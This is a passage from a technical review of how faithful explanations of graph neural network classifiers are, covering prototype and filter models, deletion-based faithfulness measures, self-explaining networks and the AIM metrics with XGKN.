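In one experiment, researchers added noise too faint for people to notice to move a prototype's best match to another part of the image. A prototype of a bird's head could then match a bird's stomach, while the model still named the right species. For each of 200 correctly classified test images, they tried the five most similar prototypes and counted a success if the best match for any of them moved. This worked for 99.5% of images with one version of the model and 93.0% with another. Training the models to resist such noise cut the rates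 to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 20 percentage points.

The other experiment used no deliberate attack. They compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which look almost unchanged to people. One model classified 80.2% of test images correctly when the test images of the same species were compressed, but only 44.8% when none were. It had learned to use traces of the compression, but the pictures of its prototypes showed parts of birds. Compressing training images at random, regardless of species, removed most of the gap. I find this result more worrying, because collecting images from different sources could easily produce the same situation by accident.

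### Optimised graphs

Similar to optimised images, some methods construct a graph that a trained classifier assigns to a given class with high confidence. They work on ordinary message-passing networks, which have no filters to visualise.

XGNN, which Yuan, Tang and colleagues published in 2020, builds the graph step by step. For molecules, it can start from a single carbon atom. A second network, the generator, then repeatedly adds a bond, either between existing atoms or to a new one. Reinforcement learning trains the generator, rewarding it when the classifier's probability for the chosen class rises and penalising it when the graph breaks a rule, such as the limit on an atom's bonds. On MUTAG, the graphs it generated for the mutagenic class contained carbon rings and nitro groups.

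GNNInterpreter, by Wang and Shen, needs no chemical rules. It learns a probability for every possible edge and node label, using a smooth approximation so that gradients can flow through the discrete choices. Its main objective is

$$\max\;\;\mathbb E\bigl[\,\mathrm{score}_c(G)+\mu\cos\bigl(h_G,\bar h_c\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $\mathrm{score}_c$ is the classifier's score for class $c$, $h_G$ is the vector it computes for the generated graph, and $\bar h_c$ is the average vector of the training graphs in that class. Further penalties limit the size of the graph and keep it connected. The second term has the same purpose as the constraints on optimised images. It steers the search towards graphs that the classifier represents like real ones.

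These constraints affect the visualisation as much for graphs as for images. The three nitrogens and three oxygens that maximise the response of a nitro-shaped filter would break XGNN's rules, because each oxygen would have three bonds. A generator that followed those rules would have to return something more like a molecule, and a chemist might then credit the classifier with chemical knowledge that came from the rules.

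Like a projected prototype, a generated graph represents every other graph the classifier cannot distinguish from it, and the search returns whichever of these graphs it reaches first.

Still, a generated graph can show things that drawings of filters cannot, because it reflects the whole classifier, including the readout. Suppose a classifier separates the two classes of BA-2motifs by counting edges. Maximising the score for the house class without other constraints should produce a densely connected graph, which would be good evidence that the classifier does not depend on houses. GNNInterpreter's second term could weaken this evidence by pulling the graph back towards ordinary members of the class, so it would be worth comparing graphs generated with and without that term.

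### Which lessons apply to graph filters

The mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues found between optimised images and photographs has no direct counterpart for graph filters. Drawing a graph filter has the advantage of showing parameters that the model uses for every prediction, whereas an optimised image is an input that the network does not receive in normal use.

Their definition of unreliability does apply, however. They call a method unreliable if someone can change its picture of a unit without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant data. They had to add new parts to an image network to do this, whereas with RWNN or KerGNN it is enough to swap a filter for an equivalent one.

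The faint noise that Hoffmann and colleagues used is less of a concern for molecules, because atom types are discrete. The smallest possible change is to a whole atom or bond, which a chemist would notice. Graphs with real-valued features, such as some protein datasets, are still vulnerable to faint noise.

The JPEG result applies fully to graph classifiers. If a dataset combined molecules from two sources, one that includes hydrogen atoms and one that omits them, and the sources had different proportions of mutagens, a classifier could use the hydrogens to infer a molecule's source and so help predict its label. A prototype picture showing a ring and a nitro group would not reveal this.

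Real examples helped people most with image networks, but they may be less useful for small chemical datasets. Olah and colleagues could distinguish a response to fur from a response to dogs because their collection contained a spoon. Every molecule in MUTAG contains both a ring and a nitro group, so looking at the molecules with the strongest responses to a filter can't show which of the two it responds to.

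The experiment of Borowski and colleagues would be easy to adapt to graph filters by showing people a filter and two molecules and asking which molecule gives the stronger response. Colin and colleagues' warning about baselines would matter even more here, because larger molecules tend to score higher with a walk kernel, so participants could do well by always choosing the larger one. A fair version would use molecules of equal size and include drawings of untrained filters as a control.

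## What would show that a model relies on a structure

Someone who can predict a filter's response from its drawing understands the filter, but the classifier may still make little use of that response. Reliance concerns how the prediction responds to changes, so a test has to change either the input or the model. Most published tests change the input by altering either the part of a graph that an explanation highlights or the rest of the graph, then record whether the predicted class changes.

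### Sufficiency and necessity

Call the input $G$, the highlighted subgraph $R$ and the rest of the graph $C$. $R$ is sufficient if the prediction survives changes to $C$, and necessary if changes to $R$ alter the prediction. Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, took both ideas from causal inference. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, measure them as

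$$\mathrm{Suf}(R)=\exp\!\left(-\mathbb E_{G'\sim p_R}[\Delta(G,G')]\right),\qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R)=1-\exp\!\left(-\mathbb E_{G'\sim p_C}[\Delta(G,G')]\right).$$

$\Delta$ is 1 if the model assigns the altered graph $G'$ a different class from $G$, and 0 otherwise. Graphs drawn from $p_R$ still contain all of $R$, and graphs drawn from $p_C$ still contain all of $C$. The degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is zero if either score is zero. Under this formula, Nec cannot exceed $1-1/e\approx0.63$, although the paper gives its maximum as 1.

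An older pair of measures, called fidelity, removes a whole part at once and compares the probability of the predicted class $y$:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+=p(y\mid G)-p(y\mid G\setminus R),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_-=p(y\mid G)-p(y\mid R).$$

A high $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ suggests that $R$ is necessary, and a $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ near zero suggests that it is sufficient.

The result of such a test depends heavily on how the graph is changed. In a constructed example based on BA-2motifs, a graph has 25 nodes and 26 edges, of which six form a house and the rest form a tree. One classifier detects houses, and another predicts "house" whenever a graph has more edges than nodes. The explanation being tested is the house subgraph.

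| Change to the graph | House detector | Edge counter |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the house and its nodes | Class changes | Class changes |
| Keep only the house | Class stays | Class stays |
| Delete one edge of the house | Class changes | Class changes |
| Delete one edge outside the house | Class stays | Class changes |

If both classifiers are fully confident, the house gets perfect scores for each, with $\mathrm{Fid}_+ = 1$ and $\mathrm{Fid}_- = 0$, even though the edge counter contains nothing that recognises a house. Deleting single edges distinguishes them by Suf, which is 1 for the house detector and 0.37 for the edge counter. Nec is 0.63 for both.

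Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, prove that the choice of permitted changes can move either score across its whole range. Their example is Motif2, a synthetic dataset with planted motifs, where a network called CIGA had the most sufficient explanations under one set of changes and LECI had the most sufficient under another. The example is weaker evidence than the proof because the gaps were only two points out of 100, smaller than the variation between training runs.

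They also found that common necessity scores don't penalize explanations for including irrelevant edges. If two edges matter and an explanation contains ten others, deleting all twelve has the same effect as deleting the two. Scores based on deleting a random share of the explanation have the same weakness. For one network on Motif2, this kind of score was 18 when the explanation covered 30% of the edges and 21 when it covered 90%. Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges, based on the average graph size in the dataset. Their score fell from 54 to 34 over the same range.

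### Deletion and unfamiliar graphs

A classifier learns from whole graphs, and a graph with a piece missing may be unlike any of them. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give the nitro group as an example. It has two bonds, while the average MUTAG molecule has about twenty. To compute $\mathrm{Fid}_-$, an evaluator passes the isolated group to a classifier trained only on complete molecules. If the predicted class changes, the group may be insufficient for the original prediction, or the classifier may give arbitrary answers for such small graphs.

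Their correction deletes less. To test necessity, it deletes each edge of $R$ with probability $\alpha_1$ and leaves $C$ alone. To test sufficiency, it keeps $R$ and keeps each edge of $C$ with probability $\alpha_2$:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+}=p(y\mid G)-\mathbb E\,p\bigl(y\mid G\setminus E_{\alpha_1}(R)\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-}=p(y\mid G)-\mathbb E\,p\bigl(y\mid R\cup E_{\alpha_2}(C)\bigr),$$

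where $E_\alpha$ picks each edge independently with probability $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$ gives back the original measures. With $\alpha_1=0$ and $\alpha_2=1$ the graph stays intact, and every explanation scores zero. Zheng and colleagues used $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\alpha_2=0.9$ and averaged over 50 samples.

With these settings, the sufficiency test would detect the edge counter. The graph has 20 edges outside the house, and all of them remain with probability $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$, so the class changes in 88% of samples. The necessity test is weak for small explanations, because both bonds of a nitro group remain in 81% of samples.

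Zheng and colleagues compared the old and new measures by taking the planted motif as the correct explanation, damaging it to varying degrees by removing its edges and adding others, and checking whether each measure ranked the damaged versions correctly. For a perfect measure, the rank correlation between $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ and the amount of damage would be −1. On MUTAG with a graph convolutional network, the correlation was −0.19 for the original measure and −1.00 for the corrected one. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, the original measure's correlation had the wrong sign in four. The corrected measure's correlation was −0.99 or better in seven, but its ranking was completely reversed in the eighth. An explanation that consists of the whole graph still scores perfectly on the corrected measure.

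*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "deleting an edge". Suppose a node averages the messages of three neighbours and loses two of those edges. If the evaluator removes the edges from the graph, the remaining neighbour's weight rises from 1/3 to 1. If the evaluator only sets the two messages to zero, the weight stays at 1/3. Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges by importance under each version and scored both rankings under both versions. For networks with degree normalisation or attention, the comparison between the rankings depended on the version used for scoring in 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and network. In nine control cases with GIN, which adds up messages without weighting them, the two versions agreed almost exactly, as the theory predicts.

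KerGNN's definition implies a version of this problem too. Deleting the bond between a ring carbon and a nitro group removes the nitrogen from that carbon's neighbourhood, so it no longer counts towards the length-0 response, but setting the bond's entry in the neighbourhood's adjacency matrix to zero leaves the nitrogen in that count. RWNN compares filters with the whole graph, so the two operations are equivalent unless the node features include the degree.

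Some evaluators instead retrain or fine-tune the classifier on damaged graphs. This makes the graphs familiar, but the scores then apply to a new classifier, which may have learned to use evidence that the original did not use.

### Planted motifs as an answer key

The correlations Zheng and colleagues report are a fair test of a measure only if the classifiers use the planted motifs. If a classifier counted edges instead, a measure that correctly gave the house motif a low score would look bad. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, object to this kind of comparison in general, because a trained network may use only part of the motif, or other evidence.

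A classifier could label every graph in BA-2motifs correctly by looking only for triangles. The house motif contains a triangle, its roof, while the five-node cycle and the tree-like background contain none. A faithful explanation of this classifier's answer "house" would highlight only the roof, three of the house's six edges, and would score 50% for coverage. For a graph with a cycle, the classifier's evidence is the absence of a triangle, which no highlighted subgraph can show. An explainer that highlighted the cycle would get a perfect score, even though the classifier doesn't look for the cycle.

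Wang and Shen generated high-scoring graphs for a network trained on coloured motifs and found signs that it used only part of some motifs. The graphs matched the motif exactly for two classes but not for two others, including one whose motif has four nodes all connected to each other. Wang and Shen suspect that the network responded only to whether every node had three neighbours of other colours. A network could easily learn this rule because message passing collects this kind of information.

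Di Mauro and colleagues built a dataset that makes shortcuts harder. Every graph contains two identical houses, and the class depends on whether the distance between them is below a threshold, so the number of motifs does not reveal the class. GIN's accuracy rose from 62% with two layers to 100% with five, because the network has to carry information along the path between the houses. The official explanation consists of both houses and the shortest path between them. Scoring against it is still a problem, because at distance three, 12 of its 15 edges belong to the houses, which look the same in both classes. An explanation containing only the houses would match most of the official one without showing what distinguishes the classes.

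### Networks that output their own explanations

Many self-explaining graph networks use an extractor to select a subgraph of the input and a classifier to predict the class from that subgraph. Several results show that this design does not guarantee faithfulness, even though the classifier never receives the rest of the graph.

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the training objectives of several such networks are lowest when the extractor returns the smallest subgraph that gets the same prediction. Such a subgraph can have a faithfulness of zero. For example, if a classifier outputs yes whenever a graph contains an edge, any single edge of a triangle is a smallest explanation. That edge is fully sufficient, so Suf is 1. But altering it leaves the other two edges in place and the output stays yes, so Nec is $1-e^0=0$, and the harmonic mean is 0 as well.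 Only the whole triangle has a necessity above zero. The smallest explanations can't identify the classifier either, because a classifier that outputs yes when every node has an edge would have the same ones for every graph on which the two agree.

A model can therefore rely on a structure whose measured necessity is zero. If a classifier detects nitro groups and a molecule has two, deleting one changes nothing, although the prediction depends entirely on nitro groups. A fair test would alter every copy at once. For tasks that depend only on whether a motif is present, though, Azzolin and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient subgraph remains sufficient whatever other parts of the input one adds back.

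Information can also leak past the extractor. If the extractor's node vectors go on to the classifier, they carry information about neighbours outside the selected subgraph, and edges with low but non-zero scores let more through. On BAMultiShapes, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 35 out of 100 for the network GSAT and 25 for GISST, although both classified every test graph correctly. Pooling only over the selected nodes raised faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases. Their paper also proves that, for ordinary message-passing networks that give different outputs to any two different inputs, the only strictly sufficient and necessary explanation of a graph classification is the whole graph, which is uninformative.

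The worst failure, an explanation unrelated to the class, can occur without any leak. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of graphs with red and blue nodes, where the class depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also has one green and one violet node, both isolated. An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier can then predict the class perfectly from the colour of the selected node, even though neither the green nor the violet node has anything to do with the class. Two equally accurate networks could also assign these colours to opposite classes, and so give the same explanation for opposite predictions.

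They proved that this kind of solution minimises the training objectives of five published designs, provided that every graph contains a suitable set of uninformative nodes. They then trained networks to produce chosen irrelevant explanations. On MUTAG, GSAT's accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 79.6%, and its explanations matched the chosen ones with an F1 score of 95%.

Networks trained without manipulation sometimes did the same thing. A design called SMGNN reached 98.9% accuracy on the red and blue graphs while highlighting green and violet nodes. On handwritten digits stored as graphs, it reached 86.8% and highlighted the background. Azzolin and colleagues had tuned these networks to favour small explanations, which probably encouraged the problem.

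Existing faithfulness measures missed many of these cases, for reasons that the coloured graphs make clear. Deleting edges doesn't change the number of red or blue nodes. Keeping only the green node leaves no red and no blue ones, and the extractor's rule for ties selects green again. Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose a test that adds back parts of the rest in any combination and takes the largest change in the output:

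$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\bigl(f(G),f(G')\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the complete network and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. In practice they try 50 graphs $G'$ per input. The test rejected 86.8% of SMGNN's explanations on the coloured graphs and 99.5% on the digits, but only 2.4% of GSAT's on the digits, where GSAT highlighted the digit itself. It can reject a good explanation because some $G'$ is unfamiliar, and it cannot detect padding. GSAT had no rejections on a dataset of sentences because it highlighted the whole graph.

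*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a network to its own explanation and checks whether it selects the same edges again. It often does not. The extractor scores an edge from node vectors that depend on the surrounding edges, many of which the first selection has weakened. On BA-2motifs, the motif's edges kept stable scores, and the scores that changed mostly belonged to some of the other edges.

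Tai and colleagues use this to clean up explanations by lowering the score of every edge that changed. The cleaned-up explanations matched the known ones better in all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points. $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ improved in some cases and worsened in others, so the method improves plausibility more reliably than faithfulness. Consistency also doesn't prove relevance, since the extractor in the coloured example returns the green node when given only the green node.

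### What carries over to filters and prototypes

| Finding | Filters and prototypes | Networks that select a subgraph |
|---|---|---|
| Scores depend on the type of deletion, and deletion creates unfamiliar graphs | Applies to any highlighted part of an input | Applies |
| A planted motif may not be what the model uses | Applies | Applies |
| A sufficient structure can have zero necessity | Applies when a graph contains several copies | Applies |
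| The selected subgraph can be a code for the class | Does not apply to RWNN, KerGNN, GKNN or ProtGNN | Applies |
| The explanation changes when the model processes it again | Possible in ProtGNN+ and PGIB | Measured in four designs |

A filter model doesn't select part of the input, so it has no extractor that could encode the class in a green node. ProtGNN+ and PGIB do select part of the input, and Tai and colleagues regard ProtGNN's variant as similar to the designs that limit the size of the explanation. But none of these experiments included either model, so we can only infer from their design that they have this weakness.

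In RWNN, a filter model, the kernel formula implies that every edge in the input graph contributes to the walk counts that determine the responses when there are no node features. Any deletion therefore changes the responses, so no smaller part of the graph is strictly sufficient to reproduce them.

For prototypes, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) likewise suspect that the inexact step from vector to subgraph reduces faithfulness. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, they found that the faithfulness of self-explaining networks varied greatly between datasets, and that it was hard to show that these networks were more faithful than an uninformed baseline.

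### Changing the filter, the motif and the seed

The most direct test of whether a filter's shape matters is to edit only that filter in a trained model and count how many predictions change. The edit has to change the shape while keeping simpler properties, such as the number of edges, the same. For example, a house can be replaced with two triangles that share a corner, which also have five nodes and six edges. A drop in accuracy would then point to how the edges are arranged. Removing one edge from the house to make a five-node cycle would change the number of edges as well as the shape. The edited filter's responses should be rescaled to the original average and spread before the predictions are compared, since accuracy could otherwise fall only because the final layers receive numbers of an unfamiliar size.

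The corresponding test for a prototype replaces its vector with that of the displayed subgraph, computed with the final encoder. If many predictions change, the subgraph no longer represents the prototype. The masking test of Liu and colleagues, which neither ProtGNN nor PGIB passed, measures how much the model relies on a prototype, but not whether the displayed subgraph represents it.

Changing the motif in the input works best when the number of nodes and edges stays the same. In a BA-2motifs graph with a house, moving the edge shared by the roof and the square into the background turns the house into a five-node cycle and closes another cycle there. This change can distinguish the three classifiers considered so far, depending on where the edge goes.

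| New position of the edge | House detector | Triangle detector | Edge counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes a long cycle in the background | Class changes | Class changes | Class stays |
| Closes a triangle in the background | Class changes | Class stays | Class stays |

The edited graphs are still slightly unusual, since no training graph has a cycle in its background, but they are much closer to the data than an isolated house. For molecules, changing a single atom can be enough. In a graph without hydrogens or bond types, changing the nitrogen of a nitro group to carbon turns nitrobenzene into benzoic acid, a real compound with the same number of atoms and bonds. This would be a sensible test of whether a classifier relies on the nitrogen on the larger Mutagenicity set, which includes compounds without nitro groups.

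Retraining with different random seeds shows whether a learned filter or prototype depends on chance. If ten models make nearly the same predictions with different filters, the task doesn't require any single filter shape, though each model may still rely on its own. Tai and colleagues compared their method with an ensemble of five separately trained networks, which discards edges that the networks disagree about. Combining the two worked better than the ensemble alone, so variation between seeds and variation within one network seem to reveal partly different errors.

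Agreement between seeds is harder to interpret. KerGNN would probably produce star-shaped filters on REDDIT-BINARY with every seed, because most neighbourhoods in the data are stars. Retraining on the same graphs with shuffled class labels would be a control. If stars still appeared, the stars in the original filters would not be evidence of what separates the two kinds of forum.

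## Measurements of faithfulness in filter and prototype models

Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) included weaker forms of two of these tests, editing the filters and comparing separate runs, among their measurements. They scored KerGNN, GKNN and ProtGNN, as well as GIN and GAT, which have neither filters nor prototypes. GAT weights the messages from a node's neighbours with learned attention scores. The six datasets were BA-2motifs, BAMultiShapes, MUTAG, PROTEINS, and the social graph collections IMDB-BINARY and IMDB-MULTI.

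### The ten AIM metrics

The AIM framework has ten metrics. The A metrics compare explanations with a known motif, the I metrics test the explanation of a single prediction, and the M metrics test the filters or prototypes. The explanation of a single prediction is the set of nodes whose importance is above a threshold. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Metric | What changes | What the score records |
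|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Nothing | Match between a known motif and the highlighted nodes (A1) or the filters and prototypes (A2) |
| I1, sufficiency | Each node outside the explanation stays with probability 0.5 | How often the class stays the same |
| I2, necessity | The explanation goes, and every other node stays with probability 0.5 | How often the class changes |
| I3, I4, robustness | About a tenth of the node features (I3) or edges (I4) outside the explanation | Overlap between the old and new explanations |
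| I5, consistency | The run | Overlap between the explanations |
| M1, correctness (nodes) | Each filter node gets new features with probability 0.5 | How much the highlighted nodes change |
| M2, correctness (edges) | Each possible filter edge appears or disappears with probability 0.5 | How much the highlighted nodes change |
| M3, redundancy | Nothing | How weakly the filters' responses correlate |

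Let $R$ be the highlighted nodes of a graph, $R'$ the nodes highlighted after someone alters the filters, and $T$ the nodes of the motif. Let $H_1,\dots,H_m$ be the filters or displayed prototypes and $E_1,\dots,E_k$ the known motifs. Then

$$\mathrm{A1}=\frac{|R\cap T|}{|R\cup T|},\qquad \mathrm{A2}=1-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\min_i\,\mathrm{GED}(H_i,E_j),$$

$$\mathrm{M1},\mathrm{M2}=1-\frac{|R\cap R'|}{|R\cup R'|},\qquad \mathrm{M3}=1-\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\rho_{ij}|.$$

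A1, M1 and M2 are averages over the dataset. GED is a normalised edit distance, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the rank correlation between the total responses of filters $i$ and $j$ across all graphs. There are only $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of filters, so M3 as published cannot fall below 0.5, even if all filters rank the graphs in the same order. This is probably a mistake, since Proszewska and Siddharth give 0 to 1 as the range of every metric.

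The corrected fidelity measures of Zheng and colleagues inspired I1 and I2 but damage the graph far less, because they keep about 90% of the edges outside the explanation. In AIM, an edge between two nodes outside the explanation survives only if both nodes do, which has probability 0.25, so most molecules would break into fragments. If a classifier assigned all such fragments to one class, explanations for that class would score 1 on I1 and 0 on I2, and explanations for the other class would score the reverse. The two scores would add up to 1 whichever nodes the explainer highlighted.

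AIM leaves out sparsity, the usual measure of how small an explanation is, because a small explanation can omit something important. But an explainer that highlighted every node of every graph would score 1 on I1, I3, I4 and I5. I3 also has little meaning on the two synthetic datasets, where the nodes have no features to change (except for GAT).

### How well the explanations matched the motifs

KerGNN, GKNN and ProtGNN classified BA-2motifs almost perfectly, but the nodes highlighted for them matched the planted motifs poorly.

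| Model | Accuracy, BA-2motifs | A1, BA-2motifs | A1, BAMultiShapes | A1, MUTAG | A2, BA-2motifs | A2, BAMultiShapes | A2, MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KerGNN | 99.4% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| GKNN | 99.2% | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| ProtGNN | 100.0% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| GIN | 99.6% | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.78 | – | – | – |
| GAT | 92.4% | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.73 | – | – | – |

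A BA-2motifs graph has 25 nodes, five of which belong to the motif, so marking the whole graph would score $5/25=0.20$ on A1. KerGNN and ProtGNN are not far above that. Marking the motif and ten other nodes, for example, would score 0.33. GKNN's 0.49 is close to the score for marking the motif and five other nodes. GIN has no filters or prototypes to draw, but with an ordinary explainer it did as well as GKNN.

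A faithful explanation can have a low A1. For a classifier that counts edges, the faithful explanation is the whole graph, which scores 0.20. Some BAMultiShapes graphs contain no motif, so any explanation that highlights a node in one of them scores 0. Proszewska and Siddharth do not say whether those graphs count towards the average.

They also do not say which atoms form the correct explanation for MUTAG. If it were a single nitro group, marking all 18 atoms of an average molecule would score 0.17, but if it were a benzene ring with a nitro group, the score would be 0.50. Scores of 0.65 to 0.80 are impressive in the first case and much less so in the second. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, regard any choice of correct explanation for MUTAG as uncertain, because the experimental labels may depend on more than known patterns such as the nitro group.

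### What an A2 score of 0.8 means

A2 uses only the filter nearest to each motif, so adding filters can raise the score but never lower it. The same filter can also be nearest to both motifs in BA-2motifs, because the house and the five-node cycle differ by a single edge. A2 does not measure whether the classifier uses the nearest filter or associates it with the right class.

The normalisation of the edit distance also matters, but the paper does not specify it. Dividing by the combined number of nodes and edges in the two graphs is one way to keep the distance between 0 and 1. The following scores for a model with a single filter are derived using this normalisation.

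| The only filter | A2 on BA-2motifs |
|---|---|
| Five-node cycle | 0.98 |
| Path of five nodes | 0.92 |
| Five nodes with every possible edge | 0.82 |
| House with a tail of three nodes | 0.76 |
| Five nodes without edges | 0.65 |

A fully connected filter, which depicts neither motif, would score higher than all three models in the study. A filter that contains a perfect house with a tail attached would score lower because of the tail. If the study's normalisation resembles this one, scores between 0.68 and 0.80 cannot distinguish good detectors from filters that merely have the right size. Untrained filters would have been a useful baseline.

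### The choice of explainer and threshold

A1 depends on both the model and the explainer. Proszewska and Siddharth compared several explainers on BA-2motifs and MUTAG and, for each model, kept the one with the best A1, or a faster one if the scores were similar. They compared SHAPExplainer, which passes credit from the filters back to the nodes, with general methods. Shapley value sampling estimates each node's share of the prediction from many random combinations of nodes, integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input, and GNNExplainer learns a mask over the graph. The table gives A1 on BA-2motifs and the running time in seconds. It includes XGKN, the filter model they designed after the first round of measurements.

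| Model | SHAPExplainer | Shapley value sampling | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GKNN | 0.49 (0.19) | 0.20 (23) | – | – |
| KerGNN | 0.33 (0.06) | 0.32 (26) | 0.33 (0.59) | 0.26 (2.3) |
| ProtGNN | 0.33 (47) | 0.32 (3.6) | 0.31 (0.01) | 0.18 (0.06) |
| XGKN | 0.50 (0.04) | 0.11 (72) | 0.10 (1.6) | 0.16 (6.6) |

SHAPExplainer matched the motifs clearly better than the alternatives for GKNN and XGKN. For KerGNN its advantage was speed, and for ProtGNN it was far slower because it has to search for subgraphs. On XGKN, three general explainers scored below the 0.20 obtained by marking everything, while SHAPExplainer scored 0.50. The explainers give different accounts of what XGKN uses, and A1 favours whichever agrees best with the motif. This agreement is a reason to call the chosen explanation plausible, but it does not show which explainer is right about the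 model.

For ProtGNN, Proszewska and Siddharth used Shapley value sampling throughout. On MUTAG, ProtGNN would have scored 0.76 with GNNExplainer instead of 0.65, so its last place on that dataset is partly due to the choice of explainer.

To test how much their results depended on tuning the threshold to the known motifs, they moved it by 0.1 in each direction and reported no statistically significant differences. The published numbers do not fully support this. XGKN's A1 on BA-2motifs fell from 0.503 to 0.379 at the higher threshold, with standard deviations of 0.110 and 0.058 over ten splits. A t-test on those figures gives $t\approx3.1$, significant at the 1% level. On BAMultiShapes, XGKN fell from 0.309 to 0.199, and a t-test gives a similar result. KerGNN's score on BA-2motifs fell from 0.33 to about 0.26 at both the higher and lower thresholds, even closer to the score for marking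 everything.

### Altered filters and unaltered explanations

Proszewska and Siddharth present their results for the I and M metrics in charts and describe the pattern in words. Their main finding, from M1 and M2, is that changing the filters or prototypes often barely changed which nodes the explainer highlighted. They suggest that the models may not use their learned concepts as effectively as intended.

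M2 drastically changes a filter whose edges are either present or absent. If each missing edge appears with probability 0.5 and each existing edge disappears with probability 0.5, the result is a random graph that retains nothing of the original. An explanation that stays the same after this change does not depend on the filter's shape.

For KerGNN on graphs without node features, the kernel formula predicts much the same outcome. For walks of one length, each response is then a product of two walk counts, one for the neighbourhood and one for the filter. The filter's count cancels when SHAPExplainer divides the credit among the nodes:

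$$\frac{S_{vi}}{z_i}=\frac{w_p(G_v)\,w_p(H_i)}{\sum_u w_p(G_u)\,w_p(H_i)}=\frac{w_p(G_v)}{\sum_u w_p(G_u)}.$$

Here $w_p$ counts walks of length $p$. Every filter therefore divides its credit among the nodes in the same proportions, and replacing the filters can change only the total credit. KerGNN adds up several walk lengths, so the cancellation is not exact, but longer walks mostly favour the same well-connected neighbourhoods. This derivation, which is not in the paper, suggests that M2 could instead be low because a filter's shape has little influence on where it responds, even though the classifier does use the filters' responses.

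M1 and M2 do not record predictions, but doing so could distinguish the two readings. Random filters may have many more walks than the trained ones, in which case the readout receives much larger numbers than it did in training. The model could then misclassify most graphs while the explainer still highlighted the same nodes.

M1 has a similar limitation for GKNN. GKNN's filters use discrete labels, and Proszewska and Siddharth ran it without node features on four of the six datasets, the two synthetic and the two social ones. With only one label available, a first-layer filter cannot be given a different label.

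They also found considerable redundancy among the filters and prototypes. M3 measures redundancy by rank correlation, which misses differences that a readout can use. For example, the cycle and house filters compared earlier rank the two motifs identically, yet a classifier can use them to separate the motifs. Summed responses also grow with graph size, which raises the correlations on datasets whose graphs vary in size.

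Explanations were inconsistent between runs for all the filter and prototype models, especially on real data. Some inconsistency would be expected even from faithful explanations, because two retrained models can have different filters and still classify alike. But if explanations varied more with the random seed than with the filters, they would have to depend mainly on the rest of the model or on the explainer.

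ProtGNN did better than the filter models on sufficiency and necessity but worse on robustness. Proszewska and Siddharth attribute its weaker robustness to its random search for subgraphs. The explainer they paired with it also samples randomly, which could account for some of the instability.

### XGKN

XGKN is KerGNN with four changes. The kernel counts only walks that start at the centre of a neighbourhood, the node features all have the same length, the pooling uses entropy, and a single linear layer after batch normalisation replaces the perceptron. The linear layer builds on the linear readout that Proszewska and Siddharth proposed in 2024.

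The first change makes a node's response easier to interpret. For example, with a filter shaped like a nitro group (O–N–O), neighbourhoods that extend two steps and walks of length 1, KerGNN gives the ring carbon beside a nitro group a response of 8, the same as the nitrogen, because both neighbourhoods contain the whole group. XGKN gives the nitrogen 4, each oxygen 2, and the carbon 0, because the carbon matches no node of the filter. An explainer that highlights the strongest responses in XGKN would therefore mark the nitro group itself.

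For the pooling, XGKN divides each response $R_{vi}$ by the norm of the table of responses and computes

$$z_i=\sum_v\frac{R_{vi}}{\lVert R\rVert}\log\frac{R_{vi}}{\lVert R\rVert}.$$

With a single filter and the sum of its responses as the norm, a filter that responds at one node gets 0, and one that responds equally at four nodes gets $\log\frac14\approx-1.39$. The pooled number now reflects how concentrated the response is. It also depends on graph size, because a filter that responds equally at all $n$ nodes gets $-\log n$.

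XGKN beat KerGNN on every published accuracy and A score, though many of the differences are small compared with the spread between splits.

| Measure | KerGNN | XGKN | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, BA-2motifs | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% (ProtGNN) |
| Accuracy, BAMultiShapes | 90.4% | 92.8% | 94.5% (GIN) |
| Accuracy, MUTAG | 81.9% | 84.2% | 89.4% (ProtGNN) |
| Accuracy, PROTEINS | 70.7% | 74.5% | 75.4% (GIN) |
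| Accuracy, IMDB-BINARY | 71.1% | 71.3% | 78.3% (ProtGNN) |
| Accuracy, IMDB-MULTI | 43.7% | 45.6% | 45.2% (ProtGNN) |
| A1, BA-2motifs | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 (GIN) |
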